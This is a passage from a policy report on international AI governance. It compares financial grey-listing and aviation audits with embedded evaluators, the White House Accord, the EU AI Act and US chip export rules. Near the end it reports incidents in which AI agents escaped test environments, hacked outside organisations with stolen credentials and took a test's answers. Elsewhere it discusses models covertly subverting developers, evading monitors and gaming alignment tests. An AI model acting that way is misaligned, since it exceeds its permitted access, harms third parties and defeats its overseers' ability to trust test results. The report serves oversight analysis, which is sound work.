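| Farias and de Almeida | 36 Latin American and Caribbean countries, 2000–2006 | Direct investment lower by 0.3–0.4% of GDP |
| Balakina and colleagues | 126 countries, 2000–2015 | No consistent effect on bank inflows, but faster growth in outflows |
| Collin and colleagues | Payments over the SWIFT bank-messaging network, 2004–2014 | 7–10% fewer payments into the country |
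| Morse | 39 countries, 2010–2015 | Bank inflows lower by 15–16% |
| Kida and Paetzold | 81 countries, 2000–2017 | Capital inflows lower by 7.6% of quarterly GDP |
| Lagarda and Verastegui | Bank, balance-of-payments and currency-market data | Inflows lower by 1.3–2.6% of quarterly GDP |

Some of the disagreement is about timing. The two studies with data only from before 2010 mostly cover a listing system that the FATF has since replaced. Kida and Paetzold's main estimate uses a window from three quarters before the announcement to three quarters after it. When they narrowed the window to one quarter on each side, the estimated effect fell to 4.8% of GDP. A wide window includes investors who act early or late, but it also includes the effects of unrelated problems.

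Lagarda and Verastegui tried to separate the effect of the formal listing from what happened before it. Besides a statistical model like the IMF's, they used regression discontinuity in time, which looks for a sudden change at the date of publication. Inflows dropped by 1.2 to 1.4 percentage points of GDP at that date. This estimate leaves out money that moved during the evaluation, so it probably understates the total damage.

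The 7.6% figure probably overstates the effect of a typical listing. Only about 0.7% of the observations in that study come from grey-listings, although the estimate stayed between 6.3% and 7.5% when the economists rebalanced the sample. By their comparison, a fall of 7.6% is larger than three-quarters of the quarterly falls in emerging economies during the global financial crisis. It would be surprising if a listing that blocks no payments usually did that much harm. For the country with $25 billion of quarterly output, the newer estimates imply a loss of $325 million to $650 million a quarter, which is still enough to worry a finance minister.

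Fear of these losses can also change policy before they occur. A study by La Trobe University (2024) found that businesses and civil society groups sometimes used the threat of economic harm to push governments to comply. If so, the pressure depends partly on how much harm ministers believe a listing would do, so an exaggerated estimate could help reformers as much as an accurate one.

### Compliance on paper

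Governments can satisfy evaluators without changing much else. Azinge-Egbiri and colleagues, whom Lagarda and Verastegui cite, argue that listing can trap developing countries in cycles of superficial compliance while they bear real economic costs. A country can pass a model law and set up an agency before the evaluators' next visit, then neglect both.

The FATF's main reply is that it now rates effectiveness as well as laws. The action plan for Monaco called for more seizures and tougher penalties, which are harder to fake than a statute, and the round of evaluations that began in late 2025 gives effectiveness more weight. But seizures and prosecutions measure what the authorities do, and nobody knows how much money criminals still launder. Lagarda and Verastegui caution that their results show listing puts pressure on countries, but do not show that it reduces crime.

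It is easier to check whether compliance reduces harm in aviation than in money laundering. ICAO's scores also measure what officials do, but investigators count crashes, so a regulator with good paperwork and frequent accidents soon attracts attention. AI safety may be closer to money laundering, because outsiders may not learn about many important failures, and governments can't wait for a series of catastrophes to find out whether a standard works.

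### Unequal rules and unequal costs

The FATF's 38 member countries write rules for about 200 jurisdictions. A country outside the group can take part through its regional body, but it has no vote on the list that may include it. ICAO is more representative, because all members elect its Council and any of them can give notice that its own rules differ from a standard. Yet the governments of two rich markets decide the American and European aviation penalties, and a small country whose airlines are penalized cannot respond by closing a market of similar size.

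Lagarda and Verastegui find that the loss of inflows from grey-listing is concentrated in emerging and developing economies, especially those open to trade and foreign capital. They also cite work by De Koker and colleagues that links grey-listing to lower development aid and multilateral lending. Even a country that does everything the FATF asked recovers only 40% to 70% of the lost flows after it is removed from the list, probably because banks that have closed correspondent accounts have little reason to reopen them.

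The FATF has partly accepted this criticism. In October 2024 it changed its rules so that the least developed countries enter the listing process only if its members agree that the country poses a significant risk. Countries that do enter it can get more time to improve. In aviation, the FAA and ICAO offer technical help, and the standards also protect people in poor countries, who are the main users of their own countries' airlines. However, a European ban does not stop an airline from flying at home, so it mainly protects passengers who fly to or from Europe or who check the list before they book.

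### Pressure on large economies

The FATF's latest evaluation of the United States, published on 1 December 2026, found that this powerful member fell short in two areas. PYMNTS's *Global Watchdog FATF Presses US on Corporate Transparency Gaps* (2026) reports that the FATF called the American system mature and highly capable but vulnerable because of hidden company ownership and weak regulation of professions outside finance. According to Pycraft's *FATF US evaluation 2026* (2026), the United States did well on nine of the eleven outcomes but got the lowest possible rating on ownership transparency and on the supervision of businesses such as law firms and estate agents. It had also got the lowest rating on ownership in 2016.

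In between, the United States had improved its rules and then reversed the improvement. Congress passed a law that required companies to tell the Treasury who owned them, and in 2024 the FATF raised an American rating partly for that reason, according to JD Supra. The Treasury suspended the requirement for American companies in March 2025 and ended it permanently in August 2026, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *FinCEN Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements for U.S. Companies* (2026). The original rule was supposed to cover 32 million companies. The new one covers an estimated 11,667 foreign companies a year, and the Treasury plans to delete information about US persons that companies have already filed. The FACT Coalition, which campaigns for financial transparency, had warned that the change risked censure from the FATF, but the Treasury went ahead with it during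 the evaluation.

The FATF responded with more frequent reporting and a three-year list of improvements, but did not put the United States on the grey list. Under the criteria for the previous round of evaluations, bad ratings on two outcomes would not have been enough for a listing, so this is not clear evidence of favouritism. The FATF has grey-listed some of its own members, including Iceland, Türkiye and South Africa. But a listing would probably have little effect on the United States. Foreign banks need dollars, so they could not cut ties with American banks as easily as an American bank can drop a partner in Kenya. The FATF also relies on the US Treasury to pass its warnings on to American banks.

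Large countries are easier to pressure when other countries can refuse one of their products. In March 2019, after a second Boeing 737 MAX crashed, the FAA maintained that the aircraft was safe to fly. China grounded it on 11 March, the EU closed its airspace to it on 12 March, and the United States grounded it on 13 March. China and the EU could act without a vote at ICAO because each controlled its own airspace. The crash also gave them a reason to act, and until then they had left the judgement of the aircraft's safety to the FAA.

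### When the loss of access matters

Both regimes depend on a market or network that the target cannot easily do without. Mexican airlines needed American routes, and Monaco's banks needed correspondent banks abroad. Iran and North Korea have stayed on the FATF's blacklist for years without meeting its demands, because sanctions had already cut off most of their access to foreign banks and both governments had adapted. Similarly, in 2022 Russian airlines flew hundreds of foreign-owned aircraft without valid certificates, and the EU added 21 of the airlines to its air safety list. But Europe had already closed its airspace to them because of the invasion of Ukraine, so the listing did not reduce their access any further.

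The countries that control access must also be willing to restrict it, although this can hurt their own companies, as it hurt Delta. Limited penalties make restricting access easier. The FAA's freeze doesn't affect existing flights, and governments could similarly refuse new AI models from a developer that breaks a standard while letting their citizens keep using its old ones. Trager and colleagues' proposal to certify whole countries for AI follows the aviation pattern, and the EU already attaches penalties to the sale of AI models in its market.

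American AI executives have shown interest in common standards. At the G7 summit in June 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called for a standards body led by the United States. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) supports the idea if governments and civil society take part and enforcement is comparable to the FATF's, under which non-compliance "meant blacklisting in the financial markets". This description overstates the FATF's power, as the American evaluation shows. The comparison is also least reassuring for a body led by the United States, because the country would be both the main enforcer and the home of many of the companies the body was meant to restrain.

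AI developers may also need foreign markets less than airlines do, because an airline without foreign routes loses a large part of its business, while an American or Chinese developer has a huge home market. Restricting access to chips or cloud computing may put more pressure on them, since a developer needs compute even for a model that it never sells. Speed is also a problem, because Mexico and Monaco each took about 28 months to regain their standing, and a frontier developer can train several generations of models in that time.

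## Shared standards and outside evaluators for AI companies

The FAA could downgrade Mexico because both countries had already accepted standards for a competent aviation regulator. Governments have no comparably detailed standards for a competent AI developer. As of late 2026, several international bodies are writing AI standards or working out how to test AI, and leading American companies have begun to let outside evaluators into their offices. None of these bodies or evaluators can stop a company from training or selling a model, although some governments can, notably under the EU's AI Act.

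### International standards and joint tests

The most established of these bodies is a committee called SC 42. ISO and IEC, two federations of national standards organisations, created it in 2017 to write AI standards. Its members are countries, and companies take part through their national delegations. A draft becomes an international standard if at least two-thirds of the participating countries that vote support it and no more than a quarter of all votes are against it.

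The committee's best-known standard, ISO/IEC 42001, describes a management system. To be certified, a company must decide who is responsible for AI risks, assess those risks, keep records and audit itself. A private certifier checks this work, and a national accreditation body checks the certifier. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, obtained a certificate in January 2025. The certificate shows that a company has a process for managing risk, not that any particular model is safe. The standard sets no limits on models' capabilities.

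The Appia Foundation intends to write more specific criteria. OpenAI helped found it, and the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit best known for open-source software, hosts it. According to OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI*, Appia will turn international standards into practical tests that independent assessors can apply, so that others can reuse the results. For example, a hospital might buy one company's application, which runs on a second company's model in a third company's data centre. If an assessor has already checked the model against a published specification, the hospital doesn't need to pay for another check. Appia can't make anyone use its specifications, and assessors would check at least one of its founders against them. Chemical companies also helped write the rules for inspecting their plants, but governments negotiated the final text.

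Government institutes have been testing models together since 2024. Their group, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, began as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The founding members were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The American member is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department.

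Singapore's institute led the network's second joint exercise in 2025. The participants tested two models, Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2, in ten languages, including English, Mandarin, Kiswahili and Telugu. They translated more than 6,000 prompts covering privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards. Another language model and human reviewers both graded the answers. On average the safeguards were slightly weaker in other languages than in English, and the gap varied with the language and the type of harm. The automatic grader and the human reviewers did not always agree, so an institute that relied on the automatic grades alone could have reached a different result.

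A third exercise, also in 2025, tested AI agents, which carry out tasks with software tools. Singapore led the tests for fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led those for cyberattacks. Because methods for testing agents were so new, the participants reasonably focused more on how to run the tests than on the scores. Practice inspections in the 1980s similarly helped work out procedures for the chemical weapons treaty.

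However, the developers of both models in the language exercise had published the weights, so every institute could download the same files. Developers that keep their weights private, as the developers of the most capable American models do, have to agree to a joint test and decide how much each institute may see.

Two other initiatives are further from testing. The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025 and appointed its 40 members the following February, over American objections. The panel is meant to summarise the evidence each year without prescribing policy, and it can't require companies to give it information. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security of 9 November 2026, including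 France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. They promised to share alerts about serious incidents and promised outside testing "where appropriate", but set no deadlines or common risk limits. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

None of these five can compel a company to do anything by itself. Each needs someone else to give it force.

| Body or agreement | What it produces | What could give it force |
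|---|---|---|
| SC 42 | Voluntary standards, mostly for processes | Laws or contracts that require a certificate |
| Appia Foundation | Criteria for checking whether a product meets a standard | Buyers or regulators that ask for the check |
| International Network | Test methods and joint tests | The powers of each member's government at home |
| UN scientific panel | A yearly summary of evidence | Governments that act on the summary |
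| Paris Call | Promises of testing and incident alerts | The signatories' reputations |

### OpenAI's plan for common measurements

*OpenAI wants the US to lead global AI standards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI proposed a larger role for national institutes on 21 September 2026, a few days before its chief executive, Sam Altman, was due to brief the UN Security Council. *OpenAI Calls For US To Take Lead in Global Efforts* (Reuters, 2026) links the timing to calls from several AI leaders for a coordinated slowdown.

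OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* mainly proposes a mechanism for making national and international standards for frontier AI fit together, and a set of common measurements and procedures for reporting incidents. OpenAI wants the United States to lead. In its account of Appia, national institutes would each learn to evaluate frontier systems, and together they would agree on methods and recognise evidence they trust.

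The measurements would cover what models can do, in particular progress towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors with little human help. Two weeks earlier, OpenAI's global affairs chief had asked governments for common ways to track how much AI speeds up AI research, and for shared safety thresholds at which development should slow or stop (Lehane, 2026, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*).

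The international plan excludes licences for developers and mandatory approval of models, so governments would see the same measurements and each decide whether to act on them. But OpenAI's Lehane also called for mandatory national safety requirements in the United States. Shared measurements could still be valuable without licences. ICAO's audits, for example, help governments that decide for themselves which countries' airlines may land.

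Many of the necessary measurements don't exist yet. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) reviewed a blueprint OpenAI had published earlier that year and objected that nobody had agreed how to evaluate recursive self-improvement, loss of control, or even a model's ability to help with chemical and biological weapons. Under the blueprint, CAISI would develop the methods later, together with the companies being measured. The institute also noted that four years after Congress passed a 2022 US law on reporting cyberattacks, officials had still not settled which incidents were serious enough to report.

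CAISI can hardly avoid working with AI companies, because they have the models and most of the people who understand them. But a company may argue for a test it already passes, so other institutes and independent researchers need to be able to challenge the testing method.

Requiring American leadership is also awkward. At a summit in India in February 2026, the US delegation advocated "the rejection of global governance" in favour of national AI sovereignty, according to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026). The administration has since become somewhat more willing to cooperate and moved to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. It may accept shared measurements more easily than an international regulator, because they leave decisions to the US government.

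### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Until recently, outside evaluators mostly tested the final version of a model shortly before its release. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that such tests could not have caught several recent incidents, because the problems began much earlier in development. A model may do damage while only the developer's staff are using it. Some risks also depend as much on the company as on the model, for instance on whether the company monitors every running copy.

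Embedded evaluators are supposed to see these earlier stages. Anthropic committed to hosting them in September 2026. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), they can watch a model develop during training, follow decisions about how to build and release it, and talk directly to staff. They can then check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, and report incidents.

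On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had begun giving this access to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six-person team has desks and company computers, and can use internal tools much as Anthropic's own risk assessors do. Anthropic is also working with the consultancy Accenture and with SecureBio, another outside evaluator, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026).

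METR reports its findings to the public, and Anthropic says it cannot veto them. However, Anthropic can require METR to remove information in categories fixed in advance, and Anthropic decides whether a passage falls into one of them. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) objected in September, before the access began, that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR had. The arrangement is still voluntary. Anthropic has compared embedded evaluators to the examiners whom bank regulators place inside large banks. Their access is similar, but a bank can't remove its examiners, and the regulator that employs them can punish the bank.

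METR's first results appeared in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR was able to publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR had kept the right to disclose the removals, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Much of the removed evidence was open to several interpretations, so outside readers can't judge whether another interpretation would be better than METR's.

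A companion review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), covered the risk report Anthropic published in August. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July had been low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. An outsider who saw only the published report would have had trouble reaching that second conclusion.

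OpenAI followed on 16 November with agreements covering four outside groups. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, describes the terms:

- Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months, to assess whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for successful results. It also expects to test OpenAI's monitoring.
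- Goodfire will study the internal workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.
- Transluce is the fourth group.

Depending on the assessment, the evaluators may see source code, training data, monitoring systems and saved copies of models from different stages of training, and may talk to researchers. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the agreements fall short of Altman's pledge in September to give outsiders the same access as an employee. Under the agreements, OpenAI decides what each assessment needs, whereas an evaluator with that access could follow up on something nobody had planned to show them.

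### The White House Accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence asks for outside checks at more companies. "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred name for AI in general, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, explain. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI signed the two-page text on 29 September 2026. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, it contains four layers of control for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

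1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend) during training and use. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and should keep models from getting into other people's computer systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes the problems they reveal.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
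4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure the company deals with the problems.

This arrangement resembles how large companies check their accounts. The fourth layer matters because it lets an outside auditor report to someone above the managers who want to release the model. Directors have their own reasons to avoid a scandal, but they also answer to shareholders who may lose money from a delay.

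The original text set no dates. On 3 December the companies and a White House task force agreed a timetable. *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) reports that each company must form its internal team and hire an outside auditor by 31 December, with no penalty for missing the date. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the January deadlines cover control standards and board reviews. Minimum standards for the internal controls are due on 31 January 2027, so the companies must hire their auditors at least a month before the standards are due. An auditor can use that time to learn how the company works, but can't yet say whether its controls are good enough.

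Trump told reporters that AI companies should police themselves, and *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes the accord in much the same way. The accord leaves open whether its measures will later become law. Anthropic's chief executive has since proposed legislation that would include risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). If Congress required the outside audit, a company could no longer end it when the results became inconvenient.

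The US government also reviews some models itself. An executive order in June created a voluntary framework for examining the national security risks of the most advanced systems for up to a month before release, as Newsday (2026) reports. The framework was still confidential in September, when a coalition of advocacy groups asked Trump to publish it in a letter hosted by ARI (2026).

### How independent the evaluators are

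Anthropic pays Accenture to evaluate it. The two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build up this kind of work. Stanciuc (2026) notes in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic itself thinks pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic aims to propose by 15 December how governments could support embedded evaluators, including by funding them.

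Accenture and Anthropic also announced a partnership in December 2025, under which Accenture would train about 30,000 of its staff to use Claude and help clients adopt it. Anthropic says evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it. Accenture is large enough to survive losing Anthropic as a partner, but its managers still have a commercial reason to stay on good terms with Anthropic. This is less of a problem for METR, which has relied mainly on donations and in the past did not take payment from AI companies for its evaluations, although it accepted free use of their models.

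Evaluators can have social as well as financial ties to AI companies. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social connections with employees of AI companies, and that it shares an office building with some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with ties like these might have to withdraw from an audit. These social ties are a weakness, but few people can evaluate a frontier model, and many of them know each other. Stricter rules would disqualify some of the best evaluators until more people learn the work. Two California bills that OpenAI endorsed in September would at least set common rules. One would create a process for approving independent assessors, and the other would require AI auditors to register and meet standards of independence.

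A company can also limit an evaluator by choosing what to evaluate. OpenAI selected the training run that METR will examine, while METR sets its own priorities and designs its own experiments within that run. Apollo will assess four claims:

- training did not reward subversion
- strong tests do not bring it out
- models have not attempted it during internal use
- OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it

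These claims are specific enough to check. A single good example in the logs would disprove the third. The last is harder to check, because a test can only show that monitors catch the kinds of reasoning that evaluators thought of.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that talk of auditing is ahead of the science. Companies rarely make standard claims about risk that an outsider could confirm or refute, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control. A model that does well on an alignment test may have learned only how to do well on the test. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) responds to this kind of problem by basing assessments on explicit safety claims from the developer. This would make it clear what the auditors had checked, but it can't supply the missing science. For now,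 evaluators can help other researchers improve the methods by publishing more of their evidence.

The publication terms at both companies are better than a simple veto. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but can't object merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how the removals affect its conclusions. The rule for conversations with employees is stricter. Apollo can publish what it learned from them only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. The restriction protects OpenAI from a careless remark by one engineer, but it could make it harder to publish a warning from an employee who disagrees with management.

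Evaluators have already published unfavourable findings. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automated research. Among other problems, Anthropic had relied on a staff survey that METR thought provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. Anthropic kept working with METR and later gave it more access, which is a good sign. But the finding did not oblige Anthropic to withdraw a model or change its plans, and a much worse finding would not have done so either. An evaluator can embarrass a company and a board committee can overrule its managers, but if the managers and directors both want to continue, only a government with the legal power to stop the company can do so.

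### Recognition in other countries

Under mutual recognition, a country accepts an approved foreign evaluator's results as if its own institute had run the tests. Aviation authorities already treat each other's certificates this way. Suppose Tarn, the invented developer, passes an assessment at home and wants to sell its model in thirty other countries. If every country repeated the tests, Tarn would lose months and might have to show its secrets to thirty institutes.

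Computer security has a closer precedent, the Common Criteria. A laboratory tests a product such as a smart card against a published standard, and a national authority that supervises the laboratory issues a certificate. About 30 countries have agreed to accept these certificates, and the authorities check each other's work. However, since 2014 the agreement has mostly covered only the lower levels of testing, except where the members have written a detailed common specification for that type of product. Governments are least willing to rely on foreign evaluators for the deepest testing, which is the kind a dangerous AI model would need.

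Recognition can also take a long time. The EU and the United States agreed in 1998 to recognise each other's inspections of drug factories, but the arrangement didn't work as planned. After they revised it in 2017, the US Food and Drug Administration assessed each EU country's inspectorate separately and finished in 2019. Both sides had been inspecting drug factories for decades, far longer than AI institutes have been evaluating frontier models.

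For AI, other countries would need to know what the evaluators tested. OpenAI suggests that an assessment should disclose the system, the tools it could use, the methods used to draw out its abilities, the resources available and the checks on the results. These details can change the outcome. Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, has pointed out that better surrounding software can let a weaker model outperform a stronger one. A certificate would therefore have to cover a specific version of a model with specific tools, and the developer would need a new one after an important change. Solaiman also noted that repeating a test may require the model's weights.

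Redactions are a bigger obstacle. A foreign regulator has little reason to accept METR's conclusions about Anthropic if it can't see the evidence behind them. Anthropic could let approved officials from other countries read the unredacted version in confidence, much as the OPCW keeps sensitive details in a protected appendix. Governments would have to trust each other with information that could speed up AI development, so a small group of allies would probably be the first to try this.

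Countries also need to act on the results they recognise, for example by barring models that fail from their markets. If the importing countries would admit Tarn's model whatever the evaluators found, recognition would save Tarn some paperwork but wouldn't make the model safer.

China would be hard to include. It was not a founding member of the network, and American companies would be reluctant to let Chinese officials see confidential evidence. Foreign institutes can test many Chinese models without permission because the developers publish the weights, as CAISI did with DeepSeek's models in 2025. But the Chinese government has little reason to accept an American agency's judgement of American companies' main competitors, particularly when Chinese evaluators can't examine those companies' models in the same way.

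## The EU AI Act and US chip controls: rules that reach foreign developers

The European Union and the United States already enforce rules on AI developers abroad without an international agreement. Developers must follow the EU's rules to sell AI models to Europeans. The United States controls the supply of the best AI chips, and in June 2026 its use of export law also made a US company withdraw two models.

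### Which models the AI Act covers

The EU's 2024 AI Act applies to any company that puts a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. A developer based outside the EU must appoint a representative inside it for the authorities to deal with. A general-purpose model is one that can do a wide range of tasks. As a rule of thumb, under the European Commission's guidance, a model qualifies if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can produce text, speech, images or video.

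Every such developer must keep technical documentation, respect copyright and publish a summary of its training data. Heavier duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the EU threshold or learning that it will, which can be before training ends. It can argue that its model does not pose systemic risk despite crossing the threshold. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk because of what it can do or how many people use it.

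The developer of a model with systemic risk must:

- test the model, including by attacking it to find weaknesses
- assess and reduce systemic risks from its development, sale or use
- report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office
- protect the model and the computers that hold it against attack

The Act does not define adequate testing or prompt reporting. A code of practice, which thirteen independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, gives the details. A company that signs the safety chapter promises to write a safety framework, send the AI Office a report on each model before release and, in most cases, let outsiders evaluate the model. The company has two days to report an incident that seriously disrupts critical infrastructure, and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, such as the theft of a model's weights.

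Signing the code is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral signed in the summer of 2025. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Meta must still obey the Act and show in some other way that it does. The Commission has said it may consider a company's commitment to the code when it sets a fine.

### The Commission's powers and the largest possible fine

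Most of these duties took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Developers have until August 2027 to make older models comply.

If the Commission suspects a breach, it can demand documents and answers. If these are not enough, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself or appoint experts to do so, and it can require access to the model, including its source code. The Commission can then order the developer to comply or to reduce a serious risk. It can also restrict sales of the model in the EU or make the developer withdraw it from that market, but it cannot stop a training run in California.

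Faisal (2026), in *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic*, gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of annual worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The two amounts are equal at a turnover of €500 million, so the percentage applies to all the largest developers. Alphabet, Google's parent company, reported revenue of just over $400 billion for 2025. If the Commission counted the whole group's turnover, the calculation would be:

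0.03 × $400 billion = $12 billion

That is about 11 days of Alphabet's revenue. The Commission bases the fine on revenue from the previous financial year, so a very fast-growing company would lose a smaller share of its current revenue. If a developer's revenue has grown fivefold since then, the maximum fine is about two days of its current revenue. An order to withdraw a model may therefore worry the fastest-growing developers more than a fine does.

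### The inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

The first companies to face these powers were OpenAI and Anthropic, whose AI agents escaped test environments in the summer of 2026 and hacked other organisations. During a cybersecurity test, OpenAI's agents, which ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research system, found an unknown flaw that let them reach the internet. They then used stolen credentials to break into the systems of Hugging Face, a model-hosting company, and took the answers to the test, according to *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026). Hugging Face had contained the break-in days before OpenAI traced it to its own test. Anthropic disclosed that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations.

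OpenAI and Anthropic gave the AI Office documents voluntarily, but the Office judged them insufficient. It sent formal requests for information about security, outside evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which draws on a Euronews report. On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could open that month or in January. A spokesperson said the Commission had only sent requests so far and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The Commission also wanted to know whether the attacks had affected any organisations based in the EU.

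*‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reported in October that some lawyers doubt the Act applies at all. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and both incidents happened during tests. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and these tests did reach the real world. But the Act defines real-world testing as a planned trial, which does not include an escape.

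The people who spoke to Bloomberg disagreed and said the incidents could amount to a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The Act's wording gives this view some support, because the duty to assess systemic risks covers risks from a model's development. A company could hardly meet that duty if the Commission could not examine anything that happened before release.

The Commission's case is probably stronger for models that were already on sale in Europe when the tests were run. Nolan's article calls GPT-5.6 Sol newly released, but OpenAI says it never intended to release the research system. If the exemption protects such systems, the Commission could punish a developer for careless testing of a product but not of a more capable unreleased system.

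### How chip licences work abroad

Since October 2022 the United States has required a licence from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to export the most powerful AI chips to China. Nvidia designs most of these chips in California but has them made in Taiwan, so the United States also claims authority over foreign-made chips that depend on American technology. A seller in a third country that ignores the rules risks being prosecuted and losing its American supplies.

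A licence can also carry conditions. In January 2026 the Commerce Department published in the Federal Register its terms for some chip sales to China. A seller could ship no more than half as much of a product to China and Macau as it shipped to American customers, and the buyer had to screen its own customers to prevent unauthorised remote use. These terms protect American supply and security. A government could also license chip sales on the condition that the developer receiving the chips agrees to safety tests or inspections.

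Chinese developers could also legally avoid the controls by renting the chips in another country. BIS concluded in 2009 that providing computing power over a network was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* called remote access "a path of least resistance" for companies that could not import the chips.

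A US rule of 19 November 2026 restricts remote access to controlled chips. BIS (2026) says the rule is meant to bring the controls on remote access into line with those on physical shipments. It applies to the chips and not directly to the rental contract. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a seller needs a licence if it knows the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo.

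"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance. This measure multiplies a chip's top speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each number it works with. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip launched in 2022, performs about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers:

989 × 16 ≈ 15,800 units per chip

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

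If 760 of these chips ran for a year at 40% of their top speed, they would perform just under 10^25 operations, the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The rule still lets Chinese companies rent enough chips for research or a modest model, but too few to keep up with frontier developers, who use far more.

Suppose a data centre in Malaysia orders 2,000 H100s. The seller needs a licence if it knows that a Chinese company will rent 1,000 of them. If the owner buys the chips for local customers and later switches them to the Chinese company, the rule also applies to that change. The owner cannot avoid the limit by splitting the chips between two buildings that work as one system, because BIS counts linked data centres together. Data centres that already served Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days to get a licence, or they "face future export restrictions". The United States cannot easily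 take back chips already in Malaysia, but it can refuse to supply the next generation.

The rule also requires licences for advanced chips that go to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for many American-owned buyers. BIS cited the risk that chips sent to these countries would end up in China.

### The first effects in China

The evidence on the new rule covers only a few weeks and comes mostly from unnamed people. Moonshot, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, usually makes a major release every six months. It expects to take a year or more between releases if it loses all access to overseas compute, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Another Chinese company, Z.AI, had planned to release GLM-5.5 in November but may now have to wait until 2027.

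However, Z.AI was already late before the chip rule took effect. One source blamed the delay partly on American companies' better defences against distillation, in which a developer trains a model on a more capable model's answers. The chip rule may add to the delay.

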